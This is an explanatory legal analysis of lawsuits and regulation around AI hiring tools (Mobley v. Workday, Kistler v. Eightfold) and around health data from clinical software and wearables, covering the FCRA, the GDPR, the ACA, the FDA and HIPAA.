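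On June 22, 2026, the court also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law, rejecting Workday's argument that the plaintiffs hadn't shown a sufficient link to the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the alleged design and operation of the tools at Workday's Californian headquarters was enough, wherever an applicant lived. Workday can also be directly liable for its own conduct without its customers first being found liable. People in states with weaker laws may therefore be able to sue a Californian vendor under California's law.

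One of the plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. The court let these allegations stand because they were among the changes it had already permitted her to make. It didn't decide whether Workday's software relies on such signs. It also dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans because she hadn't asked permission to add it, and didn't rule on whether that claim was true.

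The court has let job applicants bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although some appeals courts allow only existing employees to bring them. In July 2026, it refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together. In September, the plaintiffs asked for the case to proceed as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. They cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024, according to Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications.

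Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 10 reply. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of them. It also says these applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. That comparison proves little, because people tend to join such a case after being rejected. They would report rejections from both groups of employers even if the software were biased.

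Workday has a stronger point about the data. The records the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, so their expert couldn't compare selection rates by age. The court had earlier refused to make Workday hand over applicant data belonging to its customers, the employers. Rules that judge a tool by its outcomes can in principle cover any proxy, but only if someone has the data to measure those outcomes. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

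### Notice, correction and Kistler v. Eightfold

Applicants can't challenge data they don't know an employer is using, so New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to notify candidates, commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and a bad result doesn't by itself make the tool illegal. Mills reports that state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that the city began issuing real fines only in 2026.

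An older federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, might reach much further. It regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. In January 2026, two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under this act and similar California laws.

Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 through pages with "eightfold.ai" in the address. She didn't get an interview for either. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold gives each applicant a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, for how well they fit a job. They say it compares the applicant's skills and job titles with the post, the hiring manager and people who have done the job well, then combines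 these comparisons using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes.

The lawsuit has stronger evidence for some of Eightfold's outside data sources than for others. Kistler and Bhaumik cite Eightfold's privacy policy for its use of LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer questions. They also allege that Eightfold gathered Kistler's own social media, location and device data, but only "upon information and belief", which means they think so but don't yet have proof. A privacy policy may also list data that a company collects from website visitors but doesn't use to score anyone.

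Eightfold told the press that it does "not scrape social media and the like", as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* reports. It also says candidates can view their data and correct errors, according to HR Brew's *AI-powered hiring platform Eightfold AI faces lawsuit over hiring data* (2026). Kistler and Bhaumik say applicants never get to see or correct the third-party data.

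If the score is a consumer report, an employer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain one, and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights, so she has time to dispute mistakes. The company that made the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, show her what is in her file, and investigate anything she disputes.

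These duties would help an applicant whose file contained a stranger's posts. The National Law Review points out that a claim doesn't require proof of bias. A wilful violation carries damages of $100 to $1,000, so if 50,000 people each proved one, the total would be $5 million to $50 million. The plaintiffs also invoke a Californian law that allows at least $10,000 per person.

The central dispute is whether Eightfold is a reporting agency or only sells software. Eightfold argued in its April 2026 motion to dismiss that the act doesn't cover software that analyses applicant-provided information for an employer's internal use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion piece in TechTarget, agrees, arguing that the system produces an assessment only when somebody uses it, for example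 when an applicant submits a résumé. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* adds that a court might consider an exemption for information about a company's own dealings with a person.

On the other side, Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) argues that the case for calling a tool's output a consumer report gets stronger as the tool moves from organising facts to inferring qualities. In a 2024 circular that also supported the plaintiffs, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a company could qualify as a reporting agency if it produced scores using data from other employers or public sources. The Bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so the court has less reason to defer to it, but the plaintiffs can still make the same argument.

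The software defence is strongest if Eightfold scores applicants only on information that they and the employer supply. It is weaker if Eightfold adds outside facts about them, because background-check companies do much the same thing. In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated Social Intelligence, which searched applicants' social media for employers, as a consumer reporting agency. It is harder to say whether training a model on other people's records also counts as compiling a report on the applicant.

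According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold moved the case to federal court and in July 2026 filed the final brief on its motion to dismiss, denying that it compiled dossiers from third-party sources. In an article dated October 1, Mills still described the main question as undecided.

Even if the plaintiffs won completely, employers could still use posts or location data. They would have to ask first, but an applicant who needs the job will usually agree. A win also wouldn't cover an employer whose own staff read an applicant's posts. And an applicant would find it much harder to show that a score of 3.5 should have been a 4 than to show that an account isn't hers.

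European applicants have broader rights. The GDPR restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing and lets people see and correct their data. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a hiring vendor's score if an employer automatically rejected everyone below a set cutoff. In 2025, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision.

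### Clinical software and watches

Clinicians face fewer limits than employers on what they may ask, because they need facts that an employer shouldn't have. The rules for clinicians focus on how software uses those facts. A 2024 regulation implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits American health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, these providers have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or certain other protected traits as inputs, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination.

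The provision doesn't ban these inputs, so a heart-risk calculator can still use age. The duty to search for risky tools wouldn't cover the cost-prediction software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because it didn't use race, though the general ban on discrimination could still apply. The health department also placed patient scheduling outside the provision, so a hospital wouldn't have to check its overbooking software under it.

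The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Apple needed the FDA's authorisation in 2018 for a feature that warns watch owners of an irregular heart rhythm. Software that only encourages sleep or exercise generally doesn't need authorisation. In January 2026, the FDA extended its wellness policy to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, provided the maker doesn't offer the readings for diagnosis or treatment.

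This system can catch an inaccurate sensor before it reaches patients. After studies found that pulse oximeters read too high for people with dark skin, the FDA proposed in 2025 that manufacturers test them on far more people with a wider range of skin tones. But a company can get a heart alert authorised without proving that it prevents strokes. The rules also depend on the maker's intended use, so a wellness company's sleep score doesn't become subject to FDA review when an employer uses it in hiring.

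Privacy law has a similar gap. The main American health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most doctors, hospitals and health insurers, and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover a watch company, a social network or a supermarket. When the man with palpitations sends his doctor six months of pulse data, HIPAA protects the clinic's copy but usually not the identical copy on the watch company's servers.

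Other laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can act against companies that mislead users about their data, and its breach rule requires many health apps to notify users if they share data without permission. GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines, paid $1.5 million in 2023 to settle charges that it had shared users' health data with advertisers. Washington State's law goes further and requires consent before a company collects or shares health data for most purposes beyond the service a customer asked for. The law includes health facts inferred from other data, so it could cover a shop that works out from purchases that a customer is pregnant. But it doesn't cover people acting in an employment context.

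Some laws protect people directly by limiting how their data can be used. US health insurers in the individual market can't charge someone more because of their pulse, wherever they get the data. Life insurers generally can. In the EU, the GDPR protects health data whoever holds it. From March 2029, organisations that get data through a new EU system for sharing medical records with researchers may not use it to decide on job offers or to set worse insurance terms. This won't apply to records that people hand over themselves.
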